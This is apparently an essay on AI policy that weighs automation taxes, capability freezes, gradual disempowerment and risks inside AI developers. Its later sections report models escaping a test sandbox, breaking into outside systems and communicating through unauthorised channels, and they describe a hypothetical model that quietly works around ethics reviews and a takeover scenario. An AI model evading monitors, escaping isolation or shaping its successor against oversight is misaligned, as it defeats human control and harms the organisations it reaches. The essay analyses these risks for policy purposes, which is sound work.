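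In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the American economy, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to nearly 7% over a decade and is roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time that automation takes to get halfway to its final level from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, but Beraja and Zorzi reported 4% in their 2022 working paper, so the finding that there is a gain is more trustworthy than the size of the gain.

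*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which people choose routine or non-routine work when young and cannot switch later. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it is generous to low earners, better-paid workers can cut their hours and collect the same support. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes this less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more support.

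A 2020 revision of the paper puts the best tax at 5.1% for the decade from 2018, then 2.2% and 0.6% for the next two decades. The tax then falls to zero because the workers who could not change occupation have retired. The average gain is again small, at 0.21%, but some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%.

AI may spread much faster than industrial robots did, and economic models differ on whether that strengthens the case for slowing it. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing automation when the wage gap opened faster than it did historically. Rebelo and colleagues tested a case in which robots get cheaper as quickly as computers did from 1995 to 2015. The best robot tax is then slightly higher in the first decade, at 5.7%, but only 0.2% in the second, even though non-routine workers by then earn 2.8 times as much as routine ones. By then, robots are so cheap that discouraging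 their use wastes a lot of output, and routine workers work so few hours that propping up their wages hardly helps them. The government does better to redistribute income instead.

### Paying people instead of slowing adoption

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a government would have no reason to tax automation if it could identify the workers whom automation harms and compensate them directly. Firms could adopt the technology at full speed, and the gains would pay for the compensation.

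In practice, it is hard to tell whether workers lost income because of a technology or for some other reason. The United States has tried to make a similar distinction with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by imports. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of income workers lost to trade, payments under the programme rose by less than one cent. Broader support reaches more of the people who need it, but it also goes to many who don't, and it weakens the incentive to work. Their best policy therefore adds only about one percentage point to the income taxes that pay for general support. However, the existing safety net makes the best automation tax lower and shorter-lived.

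Beraja and Zorzi calculate how much wage supplements would cost if they were to help automated workers as much as slowing automation would. The average automated worker would need $19,116, for a total of about $1.1 trillion. By comparison, Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget has a present value of $27.6 billion. These figures make supplements look somewhat worse than they are, because workers receive the $1.1 trillion and the loss to society is the harm done by the taxes needed to raise it.

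Income support also has the advantage of working whatever AI turns out to do. Wage insurance, for example, makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Amodei, who wants to slow capability growth for safety, relies mostly on income support to address job loss. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* lists his proposals, which include wage insurance, tax incentives to retain staff and possibly a universal basic income. Of these, only the retention incentives would directly slow displacement.

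Governments can also slow automation without a new tax. Beraja and Zorzi point out that tax systems often subsidise investment in equipment and software, so acting on their results may only require reducing those subsidies while workers adjust.

### A tax on inference

Inference is convenient to tax because developers already charge many customers by how much they use. The usual unit is the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale, so a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens raises ten cents. Governments would collect it where customers use the model, so countries without AI developers would also receive revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check that developers reported their sales honestly.

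Tokens are a poor measure of work, since different models and languages need different numbers of them for the same sentence. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate tax rates for different families of models. They would also exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption is sensible for a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would cover a company that buys AI to replace its call-centre staff, so the tax would do little to slow job loss.

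Revenue is also the main purpose of most proposals in Congress. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax major AI companies at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and childcare. Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

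According to Brookings, a think tank, about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, so job losses could reduce the government's revenue just when more people needed help. Rebelo and colleagues reject this as a reason for taxing robots, because in their model automation increases total tax revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that narrow taxes on AI would raise too little and that the government should tax capital income more effectively.

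felipecalerof's tax on highly capable models, by contrast, is meant to act as a brake. Its rate would rise with the capability of the model, on the assumption that stronger systems are more likely to replace workers. A flat token tax is cruder because it charges the same rate on a tool that suggests phrases to a translator and on a system that does the translator's whole job.

This assumption is tentative in the post, and the right policy depends on the evidence. If more capable models replace more workers, the government should use the graduated tax. If replacement depends on how much firms use AI, regardless of the model's capability, a flat tax is better. If even very capable models don't replace workers, there should be no tax.

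Collecting that evidence is difficult because a single model can assist one employee and replace another. Assistance can also lead to job losses. If AI lets two designers do the work of five, their employer may keep only two, a problem felipecalerof acknowledges. A survey showing that most firms use AI to help their staff therefore would not prove that those employees' jobs are safe.

The government would also need a way to measure capability that companies couldn't easily game. felipecalerof considers using computing per query as the measure and finds it imperfect. A weak model that works on a problem for an hour can use more computing than a strong model that answers at once. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that even the tax base is hard to settle. In it, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum,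 a policy institute, asks what would count as one robot.

Open-weight models limit how high the tax can go, because a company can run one on its own computers instead of paying for a taxed service. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $20 to process a claim, a developer's model does it for $1, and an open-weight model on the insurer's computers does it for $1.50. A 3% tax raises the price of the developer's model to $1.03. The tax would have to be 1,900% for that model to cost as much as the clerk. But at any rate above 50%, the insurer would switch to the open-weight model, so the clerk would still lose the job and the government would collect nothing.

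The gap is narrower in practice, since firms must also pay to install the system and check its work. But a tax on inference does not raise those costs, so it would mostly affect decisions where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. Lehr and Restrepo's taxes of 7–16% have a large effect partly because the machines they study cut costs by only about 30%. Where AI is many times cheaper than a worker, a tax at that level mainly raises revenue.

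### What has happened to jobs so far

Most American firms do not yet use AI. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census Bureau paper reporting that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the figure was 32% when weighted by employment. About two thirds of the adopters mainly used AI to assist with tasks, and only 2% reported AI-related job cuts.

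Adoption has continued since then. *高盛AI报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that Goldman Sachs put the share of firms using AI at 25% in December 2026, with another 28.2% planning to use it within six months. The share already using AI was above 60% in computing and publishing. If every firm carried out its plans, more than half would be using AI by mid-2027.

The effect on total employment is still small. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is an average of about 5,000 a month, with only 1,200 in October. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out jobs they decide not to fill.

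Slower hiring may therefore be a better sign. Moneywise cites a Goldman estimate from April 2026 that AI was reducing US payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month. Over a year, that is about 0.1% of the workforce, a tenth of what the economy in the earlier example can absorb.

The damage is concentrated in a few occupations. Wilkins names marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and reports that unemployment among early-career technology workers has risen above the average for their industry. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August 2026 Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

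Displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find work, and those aged 35 and over seem to be hit hardest, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So average job loss across the country can be well below what the economy can absorb while there is still a serious backlog of illustrators or junior programmers looking for work.

AI is also creating jobs. Goldman estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This is more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off copywriters could quickly retrain as electricians.

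Goldman still expects much more displacement. In June 2026 it raised its estimate of the share of American jobs that AI could displace to over 9%, or about 15 million (PYMNTS, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, 2026). The layoffs announced so far are about 1.4% of that number. Goldman's explanation for the delay is that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for recessions (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026).

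Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expects another year of little hiring and little firing. Sceptics reply that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, so the wave of layoffs may never come. Nobody can settle this before the next recession. If Goldman is right, however, the losses will arrive close together, when other employers are hiring least. Job losses would then look more like the two-year row of the displacement table than the ten-year row.

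A tax that rises with unemployment, like the one in the House bill, would tighten at about that moment. It would also tighten in a recession unrelated to AI, and firms that had already installed AI systems might not rehire anyone. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects to taxing AI now because displacement is still limited and nobody knows whether a large shift will happen. The evidence supports waiting to impose a high tax but not waiting to prepare one, since Congress is unlikely to design and pass a complicated tax in the middle of a wave of layoffs.

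### What a freeze on new capabilities would change

Firms could keep adopting existing AI models during a freeze on new capabilities. Three quarters of American firms have not yet adopted any, and many of the rest have barely begun to reorganise their work around them. How much a freeze would limit job loss depends on the time horizon.

Suppose that today's models could replace 6% of workers if every firm used them fully. Without a freeze, progress adds one percentage point to this potential each year, and each improvement takes a year to reach workplaces. The share of firms using AI starts at 25% and rises by 15 points a year until all of them do. Workers displaced so far, as a share of the workforce, would be:

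| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4% | 3.9% | 10% | 15% |
| Freeze on new capabilities | 2.4% | 3.3% | 6% | 6% |
| Adoption at half speed | 2.0% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 15% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for many other numbers. In the first year, only slower adoption prevents any displacement. By year five, the two limits do about equally well. By year ten, all the firms have adopted AI even at half speed, so slower adoption has only delayed the losses, while the freeze has prevented more than half of them.

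A freeze would take effect sooner in firms that already use AI through a developer's programming interface, because they can switch to a better model in days. Hospitals and government offices adopt AI slowly, so it would affect them later. The result also depends on the freeze covering every developer. If it covered only the leading ones, open-weight models would keep improving for a while, and firms could adopt those.

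These results broadly support the common view that job loss should be addressed by limiting the use of AI, at least for the first few years. felipecalerof agrees, but thinks limits on research would also help in the long run.

Lehr and Restrepo give a further reason to prefer limits on use. In their model, welfare would have been 0.42% lower if automation technology had advanced 50% more slowly, even with no automation tax in place. Slower progress and a tax both protect the wages of disrupted workers. But the tax also raises government revenue, and a small one does little economic harm because it only discourages automation that was barely worthwhile. Slower progress makes all automation more expensive and raises no revenue.

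That estimate comes from routine jobs, which machines took over during two decades. Lehr and Restrepo show that slower progress can help under other conditions, especially if workers are slow to change jobs, lose a lot of income and face the largest advances early. AI could create those conditions. Their calculation also leaves out every other danger of faster progress. A government that slowed capability growth to avoid a loss of control would also protect jobs, unless it did so by moving computing power from research to customers, which would make AI cheaper to use.

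Limits on use become harder to maintain over time if capability keeps growing. In the table, adoption at half speed keeps job losses low at first, but they average about 1.7% of the workforce a year between years five and ten, more than the 1% that the economy can re-employ in the earlier example. The government would have to keep tightening the limit. Firms could also avoid a tax on AI use by switching to open-weight models, as these became able to do jobs that only the best commercial models could do when the tax began. Slower capability growth would keep the tax effective for longer if it extended to open-weight developers.

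## Social adjustment: time to adapt against learning from use

Slower deployment gives schools, courts, elections and personal relationships more time to adapt to AI, but it also delays what people learn from using it. A school that gets a new AI tool a year later has another year to redesign its exams. However, the school can't see whether pupils stop doing the reading until they have the tool, so it may learn very little during the extra year if nobody uses it.

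Project Glasswing's partners could look for software flaws in private because the flaws were already in the code. Social harms depend on how millions of people behave once they have the technology, and experts have been poor at predicting them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot feeds a user's delusions, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not materialise. They also mention the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

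### Releasing in small steps

OpenAI's answer to this problem is iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in small steps, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards before the next step. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most cognitive work, is better than a sudden one. It gives governments time to regulate, the economy time to adapt, and people time to work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

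OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one leap. It therefore treated weak systems with great caution as practice, and at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers make each one safe by learning from the last. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months, so it was already combining caution with learning from use.

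A more recent case supports part of the argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The failures appeared during limited use by OpenAI's own staff, so the case doesn't show that learning from use requires releasing a model to the public.

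Learning from public use also causes harm, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. A ten-year-old whose school adopts a chatbot has not been asked to accept that tradeoff, whereas an adult can accept it when choosing to use one.

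Small steps also help only if institutions react between them. Suppose that publicly available capability grows by one point a month, and a school district needs 12 months to study a model, agree on a rule and train its teachers. When the rule takes effect, it is 12 points out of date, whether developers release a small upgrade every month or a larger one every six months. The gap narrows only if capability grows more slowly or the district acts faster. With small steps, though, someone may notice a problem before it becomes large.

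OpenAI no longer relies on small steps alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman support continuing to build smarter AI but also call for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

### When it is better to wait

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or the spread of disinformation that damages democracy. If it does, each sector already using it may be unable to switch back.

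A sector should adopt the new technology when:

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss from being stuck is the long-run value of returning to the old technology minus the long-run value of having to live with the new one.

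Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls and more sectors can safely adopt. The main example starts with μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. The damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. For two speeds of improvement in the new technology, the formulas give the following results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should use a technology improving 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use one improving 3.8% a year |
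|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Except in the early years, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's capability. At the model's discount rate of 4%, being stuck with damage worth $1 this year costs $71 in the long run if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it improves by 3.8%. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. A government therefore can't choose the right speed for either capability growth or deployment without considering the other.

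The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, η and the right-hand side of the condition would both be zero, so each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

The timetable of 40 to 60 years is not a forecast or a practical target; ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Acemoglu and Lensman also warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, including the assumption that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn more, or might increase the risk.

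Their argument for treating sectors differently is more useful for policy. As in Beraja and Zorzi's model, companies adopt too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. The wrong sectors may also adopt first. Disinformation written by AI could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would delay adoption everywhere but would leave that order unchanged. A government could instead let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until it knows more.

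### When it is better to try

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that society learns whether AI is harmful by using it. Society decides how much to use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society using it then.

Suppose that full use of AI brings benefits worth 1 in each period, and that if AI is harmful it also causes damage worth 3. Ignoring discounting, the best level of use in the first period is:

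| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If use reveals harm and society can stop | If use reveals harm but society cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, full use has an expected value of 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2 in the first period. If society can stop, it continues only when AI proves safe, which has a 60% chance and is worth 1. The second period is therefore worth 0.6, and the total is 0.4. If society can't stop, the second period is worth −0.2 as well, and the total is −0.4. A bad first year is worth risking only if society can act on what it learns. (Two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript have algebraic slips and give somewhat different figures from its own payoffs.)

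When use is irreversible, learning moderates adoption. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere holds back, and a mild pessimist who would have refused it tries some. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives without any use, which Gans calls "lab learning". If people can learn about AI without adopting it, and adoption is irreversible, even an optimist has a reason to wait.

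Schools fall between the two models. Gans notes that a laboratory test can miss the ways people adjust to a technology. AI may make students' work harder to assess and so weaken their motivation, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. But the model understates what small trials can detect. It implies that a trial in 5% of schools has only a 5% chance of detecting harm, whereas a well-designed trial of that size could detect most effects on test results. It would still miss changes that happen only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as universities no longer trusting application essays. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited.

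### Restrictions in schools

Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Neither measure affects how fast models improve or how adults use them.

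The evidence on learning is thin. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

These results give more support to a rule that allows tutoring and forbids finished essays than to a complete ban, although a teacher with thirty pupils may find a complete ban much easier to enforce. The review also shows how slowly institutions learn. Four years after ChatGPT's release, researchers had produced about one causal study a month, and developers had replaced many of the models in those studies.

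Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of irreversible adoption, because chatbots may be impossible to remove even after they prove harmful. The new restrictions are some evidence against this, since both districts withdrew permission. But neither district can control what pupils do at home, or easily make up for skills that pupils never learned.

A ban also stops the district from learning about the use it forbids. Los Angeles could reduce this problem by letting some randomly chosen schools use a tutoring tool and comparing their results with those of the other schools. Results from New York's older students are a poor substitute for such a trial, because older students differ from younger ones in too many other ways.

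Test results may not show all the harm. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that institutions should ask what people stop learning to do when they repeatedly rely on AI. Each decision made with AI may be accurate and fair while a profession or the public becomes less able to question such decisions. A court whose clerks have not drafted a judgment for ten years can't simply go back to its old way of working. Long use can therefore make a reversible choice irreversible, and neither economic model includes that effect.

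### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a way of losing control that depends on the widespread use of AI, whereas the common view links loss of control to growing capability. In what they call gradual disempowerment, people permanently lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of them. This can happen without a sudden leap in capability or a takeover by a hostile system.

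The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Voting is one reason, but governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This dependence gives people power, because they can strike, refuse orders, emigrate or stop buying.

AI can weaken that power in several areas at once. Companies replace staff and then managers with AI, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. A government that raises its revenue from automated companies and runs its offices with AI needs its citizens' cooperation less. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which affects what they want from politics. A loss in one area makes the others harder to defend, since people with little money have less political influence and a government that doesn't need them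 has less reason to protect their incomes.

In a hypothetical office that decides disability claims, AI at first drafts the decisions and officials check them. The drafts are usually right, so the office keeps fewer officials and gives each one more cases. New officials never learn to decide a claim alone. Eventually the office uses AI to hear appeals and write the guidelines too. Every step saves money, and no AI system seizes power at any point.

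*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the same sequence. Institutions treat human deliberation as a drawback because it is slower than AI, so they delegate more to AI. People lose the ability to do the work, and then the ability to contest how AI does it.

People may lose influence well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the assistants' values more than their human members' values, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while people still formally make them.

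*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost effective influence, and they have no realistic means of getting it back, even if they are still numerous and prosperous. In the disability office, the second condition is met when nobody can rebuild a human-run service, even if a minister orders it.

This process requires deployment, because institutions don't become dependent on a model they can't use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI capability to widespread use, then to displaced workers who can't meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk concerns how society integrates AI and provides for people. In the notation used earlier, the danger grows with U and with how long institutions have depended on AI.

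The most extreme outcome requires AI good enough to replace people in most important roles, so a permanent cap on capability below that level would prevent it. Slower capability growth alone would only postpone it, and, as with job loss, existing models could do much of the harm in the meantime. Releasing each new model six months later would not help much either. More direct measures would reserve certain decisions for people and require institutions to keep enough trained staff to work without AI.

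### Whether people would let it happen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. He argues that the convincing versions either require misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AI does all the work, people lose their wages, but the income goes to the companies' owners, who are human. People with money also decide which cultural products succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

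This is a good objection to the claim that everyone loses power, but people who own no shares would fare much the same whether a small elite or no human at all were in charge. A defender of the theory can also reply that AI may follow its owner's instructions perfectly and still harm people, if the owner is a company or ministry that no longer needs them. Davidson accepts that ordinary market competition could concentrate power in this way without anyone plotting to seize it.

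Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, because well-aligned systems might be wiser and less selfish than people. The disability office might make fairer decisions than before. That is a reason to judge each use by its results, but people still need a way to take decisions back if the system turns out to be less well aligned than it seemed.

The two sides disagree most about whether people would respond in time. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give them a chance to understand the problem and fix it, with help from AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

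The school restrictions are a small example of such resistance. But parents and teachers could see what was happening in classrooms, and a school that bans chatbots loses little business to competitors. A company that keeps its human managers while its rivals automate may go out of business before it is proved right. Davidson's own attempt at a stronger version of the theory includes this kind of competition, along with users who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them.

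Gradual change helps only if institutions notice it and can still reverse it. A court or benefits office could check whether it can still reverse the change by working without AI for a week each year. If it could no longer cope, it would find out while experienced people were still around to train new staff.

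## Dangers inside AI developers that a delayed release leaves in place

Developers run and use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to outside users such as schools and courts. During that time, the model may attack other companies, influence how the next model turns out, or be stolen. Delaying the release lengthens this period without making it any safer.

### What can go wrong before a release

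Developers' safety policies have mostly relied on testing models shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that these tests are useful but come too late for some of the worst dangers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these tests to crash tests and clinical trials, which protect a product's future users. Unlike a car still in the factory, a powerful model can harm the public without leaving the developer's data centre.

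The simplest example is theft of a model's weights, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that switching the model off doesn't remove this danger, because the thief needs only the stored weights. Delaying the release may even make theft more tempting, since most people then have no other way to get the model.

Employees can also misuse a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains that companies experiment with versions that obey every request, including harmful ones. An employee with access to such a version doesn't have to get past the refusals that a criminal outside the company faces in the public one.

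A misaligned model could cause harm even if no human set out to misuse it. According to METR, an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before release testing begins.

Stix and colleagues give several reasons to expect weaker restraints on internal models. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so researchers may prefer to work without them. A company also has less commercial reason to perfect a model that no customer will see. And a model that helps with research needs access that the public version doesn't have, such as to the company's code and large amounts of computing power. It might even be able to change the systems that monitor it. Stix and colleagues admit that this was partly speculation, because companies published very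 little about how they used their own models.

Developers can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release, and had its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. It delayed Voice Engine partly out of caution, using the time for safety research. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

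### How a model shapes its successor

A misaligned model that helps build its successor could make the successor misaligned too, for example by tampering with the training data or sabotaging research that would expose the problem. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which an AI system pursues misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate.

In one example, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the developers give it more computing power and more independence. Ethics reviews and arguments about its objective slow the model down, so it quietly works around them. Doing this gets better results, which makes the model more likely to do it again. Eventually, it habitually evades oversight in all its work.

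This scenario requires the company to miss the evasions many times. When Stix and colleagues were writing, good practice was for an engineer to review and approve any AI-written code. They expect AI to produce code faster than engineers can read it, in which case the company would have to rely on other AI systems to check it.

Using models for research also widens the gap between private and public models, even if the developer releases them as promptly as before. Suppose that, thanks to better algorithms, a given result takes only a third as much computing power each year. Stix and colleagues imagine an internal model that raises this yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. A year's progress would then take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and a year's progress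 would take four months.)

If k is the yearly gain and L is the number of months between internal use and release, the developer's private algorithms are more efficient than those in its public model by a factor of:

k^(L/12)

| Yearly gain | Release after 2 months | Release after 6 months | Release after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 9-fold | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| 27-fold | 1.7 | 5.2 | 27 |

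At a ninefold gain, a developer that used to wait six months would have to release its models after three months to keep the factor at 1.7. If it instead tested each model for a year because progress was faster, the factor would rise to 9. Efficiency is only one part of capability, but the table shows why a delay that seems modest today could leave the public much further behind once AI does most of the research.

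### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several models escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

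OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The models, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, communicated with each other through unauthorised channels and carried out attacks that no human had directed. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

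Slower development or stricter rules for internal testing might have prevented this attack, but delaying a release could not have, because no release was involved.

OpenAI responded to the incident by restricting its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also acted because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also stopped using its most advanced models for research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet, then decided task by task what could restart. Work on customer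 products continued.

OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely serious violation, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so it slows research slightly.

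The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more work on alignment.

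When OpenAI paused training of its latest models, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This made resuming subject to a safety condition, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. Training resumed on 1 October in offline environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

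eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had accessed real organisations' systems during tests. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

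### The argument against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment* concludes that developers shouldn't delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its main concern is an AI system capable of taking over the world, whether for its own ends or for a small group of people.

The argument begins with the claim that the model doing a company's research determines the goals of the models it builds. AI 2027, a fictional forecast from the same group, illustrates this. In late 2027, a misaligned system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, also misaligned. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, but people lost their chance to prevent this when they let Agent-4 build Agent-5.

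The next premise is that nobody would keep such a powerful model from the public for long. It might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Because it would be so useful, the company and the government would be under pressure to release it before a rival released something similar. Even if nobody released it, the model might escape, or someone might steal it.

The post concedes that keeping a model inside a company removes some opportunities to take over, because the model would need more ability to do so from there than after a public release. The post doubts only that the restriction would last. This doubt is most convincing for AI that is far better than people at deception and politics, and much less convincing for the models of 2026.

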